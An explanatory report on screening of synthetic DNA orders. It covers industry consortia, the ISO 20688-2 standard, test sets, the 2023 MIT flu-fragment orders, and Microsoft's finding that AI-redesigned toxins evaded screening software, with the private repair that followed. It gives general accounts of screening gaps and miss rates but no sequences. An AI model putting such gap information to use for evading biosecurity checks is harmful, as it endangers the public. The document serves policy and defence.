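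Applicants to the IGSC must show that they can screen, and the consortium has used two sets of test sequences to check this. One is a small set of sequences controlled under export or pathogen rules. The other has 1,000 sequences, mostly uncontrolled, and presumably tests whether the applicant's software raises too many false alarms. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022) covers a November 2022 meeting of DNA providers, software developers, regulators and biosecurity experts. It describes both sets as "significantly out of date" and neither as comprehensive, so a company could pass the test and still miss many sequences it should flag.

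EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) states that the IGSC required no retesting once a company had joined. There is no public sign that retesting has begun since. An IGSC working group has tried to improve the test material, and described a prototype in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, but a better test is of limited use if members take it only once. Screening software changes, databases grow and the staff who review matches leave, so a result from the year a company joined is weak evidence of how well it screens ten years later.

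Despite the lack of retesting, the IGSC grew from 5 members in 2009 to 23 by 2022. Twist Bioscience, a large American provider, gives the number as "40+" in slides that include its output for 2023.

The consortium's claimed share of the market has stayed the same even as its membership has grown. The five founders said in 2009 that they had about 80% of world capacity. The IGSC gave the same figure in January 2018, and EBRC repeated it in 2022, when there were 23 members. It seems more likely that people kept quoting an old estimate than that the rest of the industry grew at just the pace needed to keep the share constant. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) attributes only "the majority" of capacity to the members, which is probably as much as anyone can safely say. EBRC cautions that the percentage of commercial DNA that companies screen is unknown.

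Counting companies instead of capacity gives a very different result. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) use a world map of more than 700 DNA providers, compiled by IBBIS, a non-profit that develops free screening software. Only a small fraction of these providers have screening practices that an outsider can identify. Forty members would be about 6% of 700. Some of the others probably screen without advertising it, and many must be small, so the figure doesn't mean that 94% of synthetic DNA goes unchecked. Zakaria and colleagues also stress that many providers in poorer countries fail to screen because their governments have never raised the subject, not because they object.

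For security, though, the number of companies may matter more than their combined size, because someone turned away by one provider needs to find only one careless provider, even a small one.

### When screening pays

Whether the remaining providers join depends partly on what screening costs them. In an example with invented numbers, two providers share 200 orders a week equally, and each earns $20 on an order before paying for screening. Screening costs $4 an order, mostly for the time of the people who review matches. Customers choose on price and speed, so if only one company screens, it loses 30 of its 100 weekly orders to the other. Both companies would also suffer if someone used purchased DNA in an attack, whichever of them had sold it. Each company's expected loss from such an attack is $600 a week if neither screens, $300 if one does, and zero if both do.

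If both companies screen, each makes 100 × $16, or $1,600. If neither does, each makes 100 × $20 minus $600, or $1,400, so they are better off if both screen. But if only one stops, it makes 130 × $20 minus $300, or $2,300, while the company that still screens makes 70 × $16 minus $300, or $820. Each company therefore earns more by not screening, whatever the other does, and they end up with $1,400 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes a sensible choice for itself and both end up worse off.

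Tucker argued in 2010 that gene synthesis does not work like this. He wrote that screening was cheap compared with a company's other costs, so skipping it would not give anyone a price advantage, and that the illicit market was too small to keep a rogue supplier in business. The example supports his argument if his assumptions hold. Suppose that screening costs $1 an order and no customers leave. If its rival screens, a company makes $1,900 by screening and $1,700 by not screening. If the rival does not screen, the figures are $1,600 and $1,400. In both cases, the company makes more by screening, without pressure from anyone, because screening costs $100 and reduces its own expected loss by $300.

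Buyers can bring about the same result even if screening is expensive. Suppose screening again costs $4, and 60 of the 200 orders come from institutions that will buy only from providers that screen. As before, if only one company screens, 30% of its share of the other 140 orders moves to its rival. A company that drops screening gains some hurried customers but loses all the institutions that require it.

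| Weekly profit of one company | Rival screens: it screens | Rival screens: it does not | Rival does not: it screens | Rival does not: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening costs $4 an order and customers switch | $1,600 | $2,300 | $820 | $1,400 |
| Screening costs $1 an order and nobody switches | $1,900 | $1,700 | $1,600 | $1,400 |
| Screening costs $4, customers switch, and 60 orders are only for providers that screen | $1,600 | $1,520 | $1,444 | $800 |

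With these numbers, the balance tips once such institutions place 54 of the 200 orders, or just over a quarter. The drug company AstraZeneca was one such buyer, and by 2010 it required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines. In August 2022, California passed a law that requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance favouring providers with safeguards, and to consider using the IGSC's criteria. An earlier draft would have limited the university to buying from IGSC members.

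Buyers cannot observe a provider's screening directly, but they can check whether it is on the membership list. A company that already screens therefore gains customers by joining, at little extra cost, as long as enough buyers care about screening. If buyers choose only on price and speed, joining brings in no revenue to offset the cost of screening.

Without retesting, however, members face another temptation. Suppose a member stays on the list but quietly stops screening while its rival continues. It still gets half of the 60 careful orders, plus 91 of the others, and makes 121 × $20 minus $300, or $2,120, compared with the $1,600 it would make by screening. There is no evidence that any member has done this, and a company with a reputation to protect has good reasons not to. Still, buyer demand encourages screening only to the extent that buyers have accurate information about which companies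 screen.

Evidence since 2010 weighs against Tucker's assumption that screening is cheap. In 2020, companies and others told the US health department that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper and expert staff did not. EBRC adds that investigating a flagged order may achieve nothing if the customer can get the same DNA from a company that does not screen. Tucker's other incentives still apply, including legal liability, since a company that follows recognised guidelines can more easily show that it took reasonable care. Even so, one would expect companies in the first row of the table to request regulation, as the IGSC has, because they would all do better if none of them could opt out.

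### What interviews and test orders have found

For years, the evidence on what providers did came mainly from the providers themselves. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most of them complied with the voluntary federal guidance. Around 2024, the researchers Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies about their screening. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, the companies treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until screening showed otherwise, but they varied in how sensitive their methods were, how they organised their checks and how they monitored performance. Kane and Parker blamed the variation on a lack of standardised oversight. The IGSC had published its first harmonised protocol fifteen years earlier, but screening was evidently still only partly harmonised.

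A team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested screening as it stood in October 2023 by placing orders. With the FBI's approval, it ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 providers. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee that 36 of them shipped DNA, enough in total to make the virus three times over. The companies broke no law by filling the orders. The team also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

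IGSC members did about as badly as non-members. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of the 13 members in the test shipped, which leaves 24 of the 25 non-members. These rates, 92% and 96%, each reflect a single company that did not ship, and if the one member had shipped too, members would have done worse than non-members. The test therefore can't show whether membership makes a small difference, but it makes a large one hard to believe, at least for orders like these. Only one of the 38 companies detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

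The IGSC called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it argued that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This objection deserves to be taken seriously, because a test of how companies treat a suspicious stranger works only if they think they are dealing with one, and a well-known university is the kind of customer the protocol tells members to serve.

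Esvelt describes the orders differently. He testified that the buyer had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. If so, a company that looked into the customer had reason to ask questions, and one company did. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the IGSC speaks for some of the companies that shipped the orders and Esvelt is a founder of SecureDNA, which offers its own free screening system. The protocol requires IGSC members to keep screening records, which could settle much of the dispute but are not public.

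If the IGSC is right that its members followed the protocol, then the protocol allowed a buyer with a respectable connection to collect this material, apparently without showing any approval to work with it. The fault would then lie in the protocol rather than in the companies' compliance. Esvelt did not blame only the companies. He told the senators that providers do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

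About four months after the study appeared, the IGSC published version 3.0 of its protocol, which gave fuller advice on judging customers. It is not known whether members now handle such orders differently. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan for a broader exercise, in which a team would send test orders to companies through their normal ordering systems and analyse how they responded. EBRC intended to ask the companies beforehand what would be most useful to test, which might have avoided another argument about whether the test was fair. No results appear to be public.

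## The ISO standard for synthetic DNA and the consortia that supply its details

The gene synthesis companies wrote their protocol for their own use. In March 2024, six months before the protocol's third version appeared, ISO published a formal standard for makers of synthetic DNA, ISO 20688-2, which any company can buy and follow. The standard recommends screening but does not specify which sequences companies should flag or how they should assess customers. Two consortia are now working on those details, and a non-profit in Geneva plays a leading role in both.

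### How ISO adopts a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each member country. A DNA company has no vote at ISO, but it can offer experts to its national body, which sends delegates to ISO's technical committees and casts the country's vote.

A rulebook called the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedure. A new project needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and four or five of them must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a working draft for the committee to comment on. National bodies then vote on a "draft international standard". It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If the drafters make technical changes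 afterwards, a final draft goes to another ballot with the same thresholds.

The second threshold gives countries outside the committee some power to block a text. If 24 participating members vote 18 to 6 in favour, the draft passes. If six other national bodies also vote and three of them vote no, there are nine votes against out of 30, and the draft fails. ISO gives each country one vote, so a country with one DNA company has the same vote as the United States. At IEEE, individuals or organisations vote instead.

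ISO's biotechnology committee, TC 276, prepared the DNA standard, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (2024), which came out two months late. The standard names the committee but not the experts who drafted the text or the countries that voted for it, so a reader can't tell who argued for or against its biosecurity clauses. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, so the next scheduled review could be as late as 2029.

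### What ISO 20688-2 requires

Most of the standard's 29 pages are about product quality. It covers equipment, raw materials, purity, accuracy and storage. It applies to double-stranded DNA shorter than 10 million base pairs (the paired letters of the two strands), but not to RNA or single-stranded DNA.

The biosecurity provisions resemble a short version of the IGSC protocol. Producers should screen orders longer than 50 base pairs, or follow regional guidelines on length. After a match, a producer must investigate the order further or reject it. If the order contains DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the producer must get a written description of the intended use and, where possible, verify that it fits the customer's activities. ISO recommends keeping records of such orders for at least eight years.

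The ISO standard recommends sequence screening but does not require it. Its wording is "All DNA producers should use a sequence screening mechanism", and in ISO's drafting "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. The standard uses "shall" in requiring laboratory chemicals to be of molecular biology grade. A producer has to document some process for assessing biosecurity risk, but it could apparently skip sequence screening and still meet every stated requirement. The duties that follow a match are stricter, but a company that does not screen would never trigger them.

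The ISO standard's clause on biorisk management says that a producer "can" establish such a system, and it is easy to miss that this wording is not a requirement. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a law article, says that providers "must have" biorisk management under the standard.

The definition of a sequence of concern is also loose. ISO's wording covers sequences of at least 50 base pairs that "either encode for biological functions or directly endow or enhance toxicity or pathogenicity". Taken literally, the first condition includes almost any gene, such as the one for insulin. This is probably a drafting error, but an auditor would still have to use the wording.

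On customers, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared ISO 20688-2 with three other texts from 2024. They marked whether each text mentioned or required 27 practices, such as checking sanctions lists or asking for a government-issued identity document. Adding up their marks gives these totals:

| Text | Explicit | Partial or implied | Absent |
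|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| UK guidance | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| IGSC protocol, version 3.0 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| ISO 20688-2 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The most formal of the four texts is therefore the least specific. This may be partly because many countries had to agree on it, and a rule that depends on, say, a national licence for laboratory work is useless in a country that doesn't issue one.

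Independent bodies, rather than ISO itself, audit and certify companies against many ISO standards. A company can also declare its own conformity. In *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, the IGSC's working group noted that no authority existed to certify sequence screening. An auditor in 2024 would also have lacked an agreed list of what a good screening system should catch.

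### A guide for applying the standard

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a non-profit in Geneva that grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reported its launch at the Munich Security Conference. IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism, a free screening program. In November 2025 it launched the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which is writing a guide to ISO 20688-2, along with workflows and templates for producers. According to Carter and colleagues, the guide was still in preparation as of July 2026.

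IBBIS has already published forms that give an idea of what such templates involve. Every new customer fills in one form with their name, contact details and institution, and states whether they will use the DNA themselves. Anyone who orders a sequence of concern fills in another with details of their research record, the intended use and a biosafety officer's approval. The provider's staff can use a separate guide to evaluate the answers.

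Writing the forms exposed problems that a general clause need not address. An early draft called for a biosafety officer's approval from every established life sciences institution. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. The form now lets a provider rely on at least two other signs, such as legal registration or an official licence. Checking that an email address matches the customer's institution is also a problem in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa, where researchers often use personal accounts even when they work at well-known universities. Customers who must describe what the DNA is for often write only "research purposes".

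Carter and colleagues, two of whom work for IBBIS, conclude that customer screening is not yet standardised enough for anyone to certify. They suggest starting with a minimum that all providers could accept, such as extra checks on anyone who tries to stay anonymous, wants delivery to a home address or appears on the United Nations sanctions list.

### Viral parts with everyday uses

ISO recommends screening against a list of pathogens and toxins, but such a list doesn't determine how to handle a particular sequence. A dangerous organism contains many sequences that are harmless by themselves, including some that laboratories use every day.

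Two common examples are 2A peptides and internal ribosome entry sites (IRESs). Both let a cell make several proteins from one piece of DNA, which is useful in gene therapy and in reprogramming cells. *Platform-dependent performance of P2A and IRES linkers in multicistronic gene expression* calls them the most widely adopted methods for this purpose. Both come from viruses. Scientists discovered the first 2A peptide in the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects livestock and is on export control lists. A 2A peptide has 18 to 22 amino acids, each encoded by three letters of DNA, so the DNA for one is 54 to 66 letters long, just over ISO's 50-letter threshold.

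A rule that flags any DNA sequence unique to a regulated pathogen is simple and cautious, but it requires the provider's staff to question gene therapy researchers about a routine component. Exempting common laboratory parts avoids that work, but somebody then has to decide which parts to exempt and take responsibility for the list.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, ran SecureDNA's screening system on more than 150,000 sequences that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system put 0.45% of them in a "common" category for familiar parts, such as a 2A peptide, that originated in a regulated organism or a human virus. Another 0.85% matched a regulated organism or human virus in some other way. A provider that treated the common parts like the rest would have about 50%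 more flagged sequences to investigate.

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) uses these parts to show the risks companies face when there is no agreed answer on what to flag. A provider that flags them may lose customers to one that does not, and a provider that ships them without question could be fined if a regulator later disagrees.

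The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) exists to produce such answers. It grew out of the IGSC's working group on test sets in 2024 and announced itself in October 2025. Its main text is a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether to flag a sequence. Any member who finds a gap can raise it for discussion. Someone then drafts a proposal that cites scientific evidence and gives examples of what would change. When the moderators think no serious technical objection remains, they give members a week's notice and a week to vote. The SBRC borrowed this approach, called rough consensus, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

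If the members agreed that 2A peptides were low-risk when ordered as laboratory parts, they would add a clause to the rubric, search their test sequences for such parts and change any labels that conflicted with it. Companies could then cite the decision, and an assessor could check whether their software followed it. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) reports a decision of this kind on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery with which all cells make proteins, but not on 2A or IRES parts. The members agreed that the ribosomal RNA genes should not be flagged and corrected the test sequences that were labelled otherwise.

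### Putting a number on disagreement

Assessors need test sequences to apply a rubric, and the IGSC's working group built the first prototype set between March and September 2023. Four makers of screening tools (Aclid, Battelle, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Raytheon BBN) and two DNA providers (Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies) took part. Each tool screened the same sequences from three groups that include controlled organisms: a group of animal viruses, the tularaemia bacterium and its relatives, and the fungi that cause valley fever.

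The group labeled a sequence "Flag" if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it, and "No Flag" if at least two tools cleared it and none flagged it. If no tool flagged it but there was too little evidence to clear it, the label was "Optional Flag". When one tool flagged a sequence and another cleared it, the group had to discuss the conflict. This would happen with a 2A peptide that one tool classifies as viral and another as a laboratory part.

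The tools agreed on all the viral sequences and flagged nearly all of them. They conflicted on 11.1% of the bacterial sequences (125) but only 1.7% of the fungal ones. The fungal rate was low mostly because the tools gave the same "Optional Flag" result for genes whose function is unknown, which made up nearly five-sixths of the consistent fungal results. Only about one fungal sequence in six was clearly flagged or cleared. Software can't resolve the unclear cases, and it can take an expert several hours to research one sequence by hand.

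The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked a narrower question, whether today's tools can identify the clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long. NIST labelled 499 as concerning, because they came from harmful genes in regulated bacteria and viruses, and 500 as benign. Four tool makers received the fragments without the labels, and NIST ran two more tools itself.

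All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 of the fragments, and no more than two tools disagreed with NIST on any fragment. The best tools missed one of the 499 concerning fragments, while the weakest missed 24, a sensitivity of 95.2%. Many of the disagreements were about definitions. For example, NIST counted one gene as harmful, but one tool cleared it because versions of it have ordinary metabolic functions in many bacteria. Of the 33 benign fragments that at least one tool flagged, 17 involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives.

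NIST and the tool makers used these results to set a pass mark for providers of 95% sensitivity and 75% accuracy. The planned test has 200 concerning and 200 benign sequences, so a provider must catch at least 190 of the concerning ones and classify at least 300 of the 400 correctly. A provider that catches exactly 190 could wrongly flag 90 benign sequences and still pass, but one that flagged everything would get only 50% accuracy and fail. The mark is lenient about false alarms because they mostly burden the provider, whereas the public bears the risk of a miss. All six tools could already pass, so the test mainly separates providers that screen competently from those that screen barely or not at all. Since October 2025, IBBIS and SecureDNA have offered providers blinded, pass-or-fail tests based on NIST's material.

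The SBRC revisited the hard cases on a much larger scale. It assembled about 1.1 million sequences, covering every organism in the IGSC's Regulated Pathogen Database, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered parts. Four tools gave firm, compatible answers on 80.5% of the sequences and openly conflicting answers on 4.4%. (Beal and Alexanian had earlier reported 76.4% and 5.1%, from unpublished results.) For sequences from controlled organisms and toxins alone, firm agreement was 52.8%.

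The members then spent eleven months on the rubric, giving priority to pandemic viruses. They withdrew one of their 23 proposals. Eighteen passed unanimously, and four had a single vote against, over matters such as wording or time to read the text. The number of disputed sequences fell by 44.3% for controlled viruses but by only 10.7% overall, from roughly 48,000 to 43,000. One dispute concerned a South American virus related to Andes virus, which the members decided should be flagged. The tool makers have updated their software to match.

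These figures measure agreement between the tools, which Alexanian and colleagues note have no inherent authority. Four tools can share a mistake, especially when they draw on the same public databases. Their makers now adjust them to the SBRC's labels, so a high score on its test set will show that a tool follows the consortium's decisions, but not that the decisions are right. Outside scientists can't easily check the labels because the SBRC licenses the test sets only to qualified organisations. It restricts access because a list of what screening does and does not catch could help someone who wants to cause harm.

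### The argument for enforceable standards

Beal and Alexanian lead the SBRC, and their 2025 paper makes the fullest case for its approach. They first argue that careful companies are at a disadvantage because there is no agreed way to verify a provider's claim to screen well. Governments hesitate to punish bad screening without an agreed definition of good screening, and providers have reason to oppose penalties for breaking a rule they can't interpret. As early as 2006, an official US advisory board asked the government to clarify which genetic elements its export controls covered. Beal and Alexanian know of no government in the United States, Britain or the EU that is building the sequence database needed to clarify this.

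They propose that industry write the definition, with regulators taking part. The members need only mark which sequences are clearly dangerous, which are clearly benign and which they still dispute. Regulators would test companies on the clear cases alone, so a responsible company would face no "trick questions". Companies that already screen would adopt the standard first, certification would bring in those that see a commercial advantage, and legal penalties would deal with the rest.

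This plan is attractive because it makes partial agreement useful, and the NIST results support it, since six independently built tools agreed on nearly all the clear cases. The bigger difficulty is the number of unclear cases. Nearly half of the sequences from controlled organisms and toxins had no firm label before the rubric, and version 1.0 of the rubric did little for bacteria and fungi. Beal and Alexanian reply that the risks in the grey area are probably not very high, and Alexanian and colleagues add that a gene that scientists barely understand is hard to misuse. That is reasonable for an obscure fungal gene, though less so as AI gets better at predicting what genes do. It is a weaker answer for toxins, because some classes of toxin had the highest rates of dispute in the collection, and the tools defined the risk from them differently.

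Beal and Alexanian say that companies have an incentive to propose benign sequences for the "No Flag" label, because each one reduces their work. They count this as an advantage, since security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe. Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025), who work outside the DNA companies, also favor a narrower definition in *The Case for Limiting “Sequences of Concern” to Those with Demonstrated Pathogenic Function*, and point to the costs that screening imposes on providers. But the same incentive could lead to too many sequences being labeled "No Flag", and the voting record can't rule that out. A proposal reaches a vote only after the moderators believe that the members agree, so votes would probably be near-unanimous whether or not the right people were in the discussion. Regulators who test the labels themselves would be a better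 safeguard.

The paper also includes a timetable, so part of its argument is easy to test. Sequence screening has gone roughly to plan. The SBRC finished its first release in September 2025, as scheduled, and voluntary testing was available by October. Beal and Alexanian hoped for a US certification mandate by the third quarter of 2026, and the new federal policy came on 5 November. Customer screening is well behind. They expected enforceable standards for it in the first quarter of 2026, but in July Alexanian co-authored the paper by Carter and colleagues that found it unready for certification. The dispute over the 2023 MIT test was largely about whether providers should have trusted the customer, which a better list of sequences would not have settled.

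### Who belongs and who pays

According to its 2026 figures, the SBRC has a membership of more than 30 organisations and 120 people, including the IGSC, all the major makers of screening tools and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Members pay a total of more than $100,000 a year in fees, except for some 40 scientific and governance experts, who advise for free. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, matches the fees, and Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, provides core funding to IBBIS, which hosts the SBRC. It is less clear who belongs to the DNA Screening Standards Consortium or whether it has any money beyond what IBBIS provides.

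IBBIS therefore has several roles that formal certification schemes usually try to keep apart. It makes a screening tool, hosts the group that decides what such tools should flag, leads the group that is writing the guide to the ISO standard, and runs a test for providers. Two of the SBRC's three moderators in 2026 were from IBBIS, one of whom was moving to Sentinel Bio, and the third was from RTX BBN, which sells a screening tool. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know enough to do this work. The overlap would matter more if a provider's access to federally funded customers came to depend on the test result.

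The SBRC also has little funding for a body whose definitions governments may adopt. It says regulators are already incorporating its work into their standards, and it has briefed officials in the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU. Yet its funding ran only to the end of 2026, and it was asking donors for between $162,500 and $539,800 to continue through 2027. With the larger sum, it expected to have technical standards ready by mid-2027 to support mandatory screening. Its remaining work includes most controlled bacteria and fungi, dangerous pathogens that no government regulates yet, and test sets for proteins that AI has redesigned.

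## How industry responded when AI-designed proteins passed DNA screening

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that the screening software at two large DNA providers missed thousands of AI-redesigned versions of the toxin ricin. They told a few companies and officials and worked privately with the software's makers to fix it. Two years later, they published the full study but withheld the most sensitive data. The DNA industry had no agreed procedure for handling such discoveries, so the group borrowed one from computer security.

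### Why resemblance is an imperfect guide

Sequence screening relies mostly on resemblance to known dangerous sequences. This works well for natural genes because evolution mostly modifies existing genes, so natural proteins that do the same job often have similar sequences.

But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape. AI design tools can propose sequences not found in nature. Some of these might behave like a known toxin without closely resembling its sequence, which leaves the software less to match. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that AI tools "kind of break the link" between a protein's risk and its similarity to natural sequences.

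The industry had faced a milder version of this problem before, when biologists began routinely rewriting genes to work in different organisms. Some companies had compared only DNA sequences, but now every company had to compare the encoded proteins as well, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS recalled in the same podcast.

### Ten months of repair in private

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, came across the new problem while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used freely available design tools to produce the ricin variants, which existed only as computer files. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they then asked the leaders of Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) whether the companies' screening would catch the variants. The screening caught almost none of them.

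Horvitz and Wittmann next showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official came to the workshop with the paper and advised Horvitz not to distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

From then on the group treated the finding as a "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no days to fix. Someone who finds such a flaw usually tells the software's maker in confidence and allows time for a repair before telling the public. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a small response team to handle the finding in a similar way. The team included toolmakers (Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN), the two DNA providers, IBBIS and a researcher at the University of Birmingham.

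The team had to decide whom else to tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN, raised the question early, and the members settled on a rough rule that they could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

This process had few features of formal standard-setting. Microsoft assembled the group, outsiders could not see the work, and there was no vote or appeal. But an open consultation would have revealed the flaw before anyone had fixed it. The private route was also fast, and Wittmann said the main screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two.

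That fix dealt with ricin, and the team needed to know whether it would work for other proteins. Diggans and Beal listed 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export or similar controls, and 10 viral proteins. Wittmann generated about 76,000 redesigned versions of them, and the team ran these through four screening tools before and after repair. The team also used software to predict which designs would keep the original protein's shape, since those were most likely to work.

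The results appear in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), published in *Science* in October 2025. The original tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins but did much worse on the redesigned ones, and one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. After the repairs, the tools missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The 3% probably refers to the designs most likely to work, the group for which the *Science* paper reports the improvement, so it should not be applied to all 76,000 variants.

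Not every sequence that screening missed would make a usable weapon. The team made none of the proteins, so it did not test whether they worked. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory work an important reality check but noted that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. In a separate study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using safe proteins as stand-ins. They concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. The flaw in screening was real, but exploiting it in 2025 would have been much harder than the raw miss rates suggest.

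Around July 2024, the team told IGSC members about the flaw and where to get the updated software. Diggans said that members were grateful, partly because the warning came with a fix they could install. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* states that the group delayed public disclosure until the protections were "widely adopted", but does not say how many companies installed them. Most of the world's providers are outside the IGSC, and any that wrote their own software or do no screening would not have benefited from the fix.

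Microsoft appears to recognise this limit. Its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) presents the project as evidence that safeguards can keep up with AI. But it also describes most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven, and supports a bill in Congress to make it mandatory.

### Who may see the data

Fixing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said that the group expanded its first paper within two months, then spent a year and a half to two years working out how to release the information. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity experts advising the group wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could check and build on the work, while others wanted very little released.

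*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint, omitted many details. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the group's first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since the group wanted to prevent malicious readers from reproducing the designs.

The compromise was managed access: the published paper contains much more than the preprint did, and IBBIS holds the rest in three tiers. The first has the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds data on whether the screening tools caught them, and the third has the software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Those approved sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should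 get access, and that anyone IBBIS rejects will receive the reasons and can contest them.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk subsides, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

The arrangement differs from software practice in one important way. Security researchers often publish the details of a flaw once a patch is available, because users can then protect themselves by installing it. In this case the patch was incomplete and some providers might never install it, so the details could remain useful to an attacker for years.

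Alexanian explained that the argument for withholding data depends on how much each piece would help someone who could already get the design tools for free. A list of sequences might save that person a little work, and a list showing which ones screening had missed would save more. Readers who only want to know whether screening has a problem, and how large it is, don't need either list.

One objection is that withholding the data does little to stop an expert, since by Beal's own test some people could repeat the experiment in hours. It may still stop someone less skilled, but nobody knows how many such people exist. Twist has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and Diggans thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". A rare threat weakens the case for secrecy, though it also means that few people lose much by having to apply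 for the data.

Secrecy can also slow defence. Some of the experts consulted for the study argued that nobody can build protections against a danger they are not allowed to study. Data also makes warnings more persuasive. Alexanian said that protein designers who had signed a pledge on responsible AI use found the study more convincing than earlier warnings, which had often contained little evidence.

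An outside scientist who wants to check the findings in full needs permission from IBBIS, which has a stake in them. Although Michigan Public describes IBBIS as a third party, its own Alexanian co-wrote the study, and it makes a screening tool. The expert committee and the written reasons reduce this problem. An appeal to someone outside IBBIS would reduce it further, but the published descriptions of the scheme don't mention one.

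The researchers hope that others will copy the process. Diggans wanted the test repeated every six months, and pointed out in 2025 that the design tools it used were already two years old. Alexanian said that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other researchers who held sensitive data, and according to Longterm Wiki, IBBIS's work now includes "Vulnerability Disclosure". So far, the clearest case of reuse is a second study by largely the same people.

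### Short pieces of redesigned sequences

That study tested whether the repaired tools could still recognise a redesigned sequence from only a short piece of it. Length matters because most screening rules set a minimum. The 2024 federal framework called for screening sequences of 200 nucleotides (letters) or more, with the minimum falling to 50, the same as ISO's, by October 2026.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the four tools on pieces of 1,036 harmless sequences and 5,505 others, nearly all of them redesigned proteins of concern that seemed likely to work. Two tools stayed reliable on pieces as short as about 50 nucleotides without further changes. The third missed more sequences of concern as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Upgraded versions of both did better, and their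 makers had developed some of the upgrades before seeing the results and some in response.

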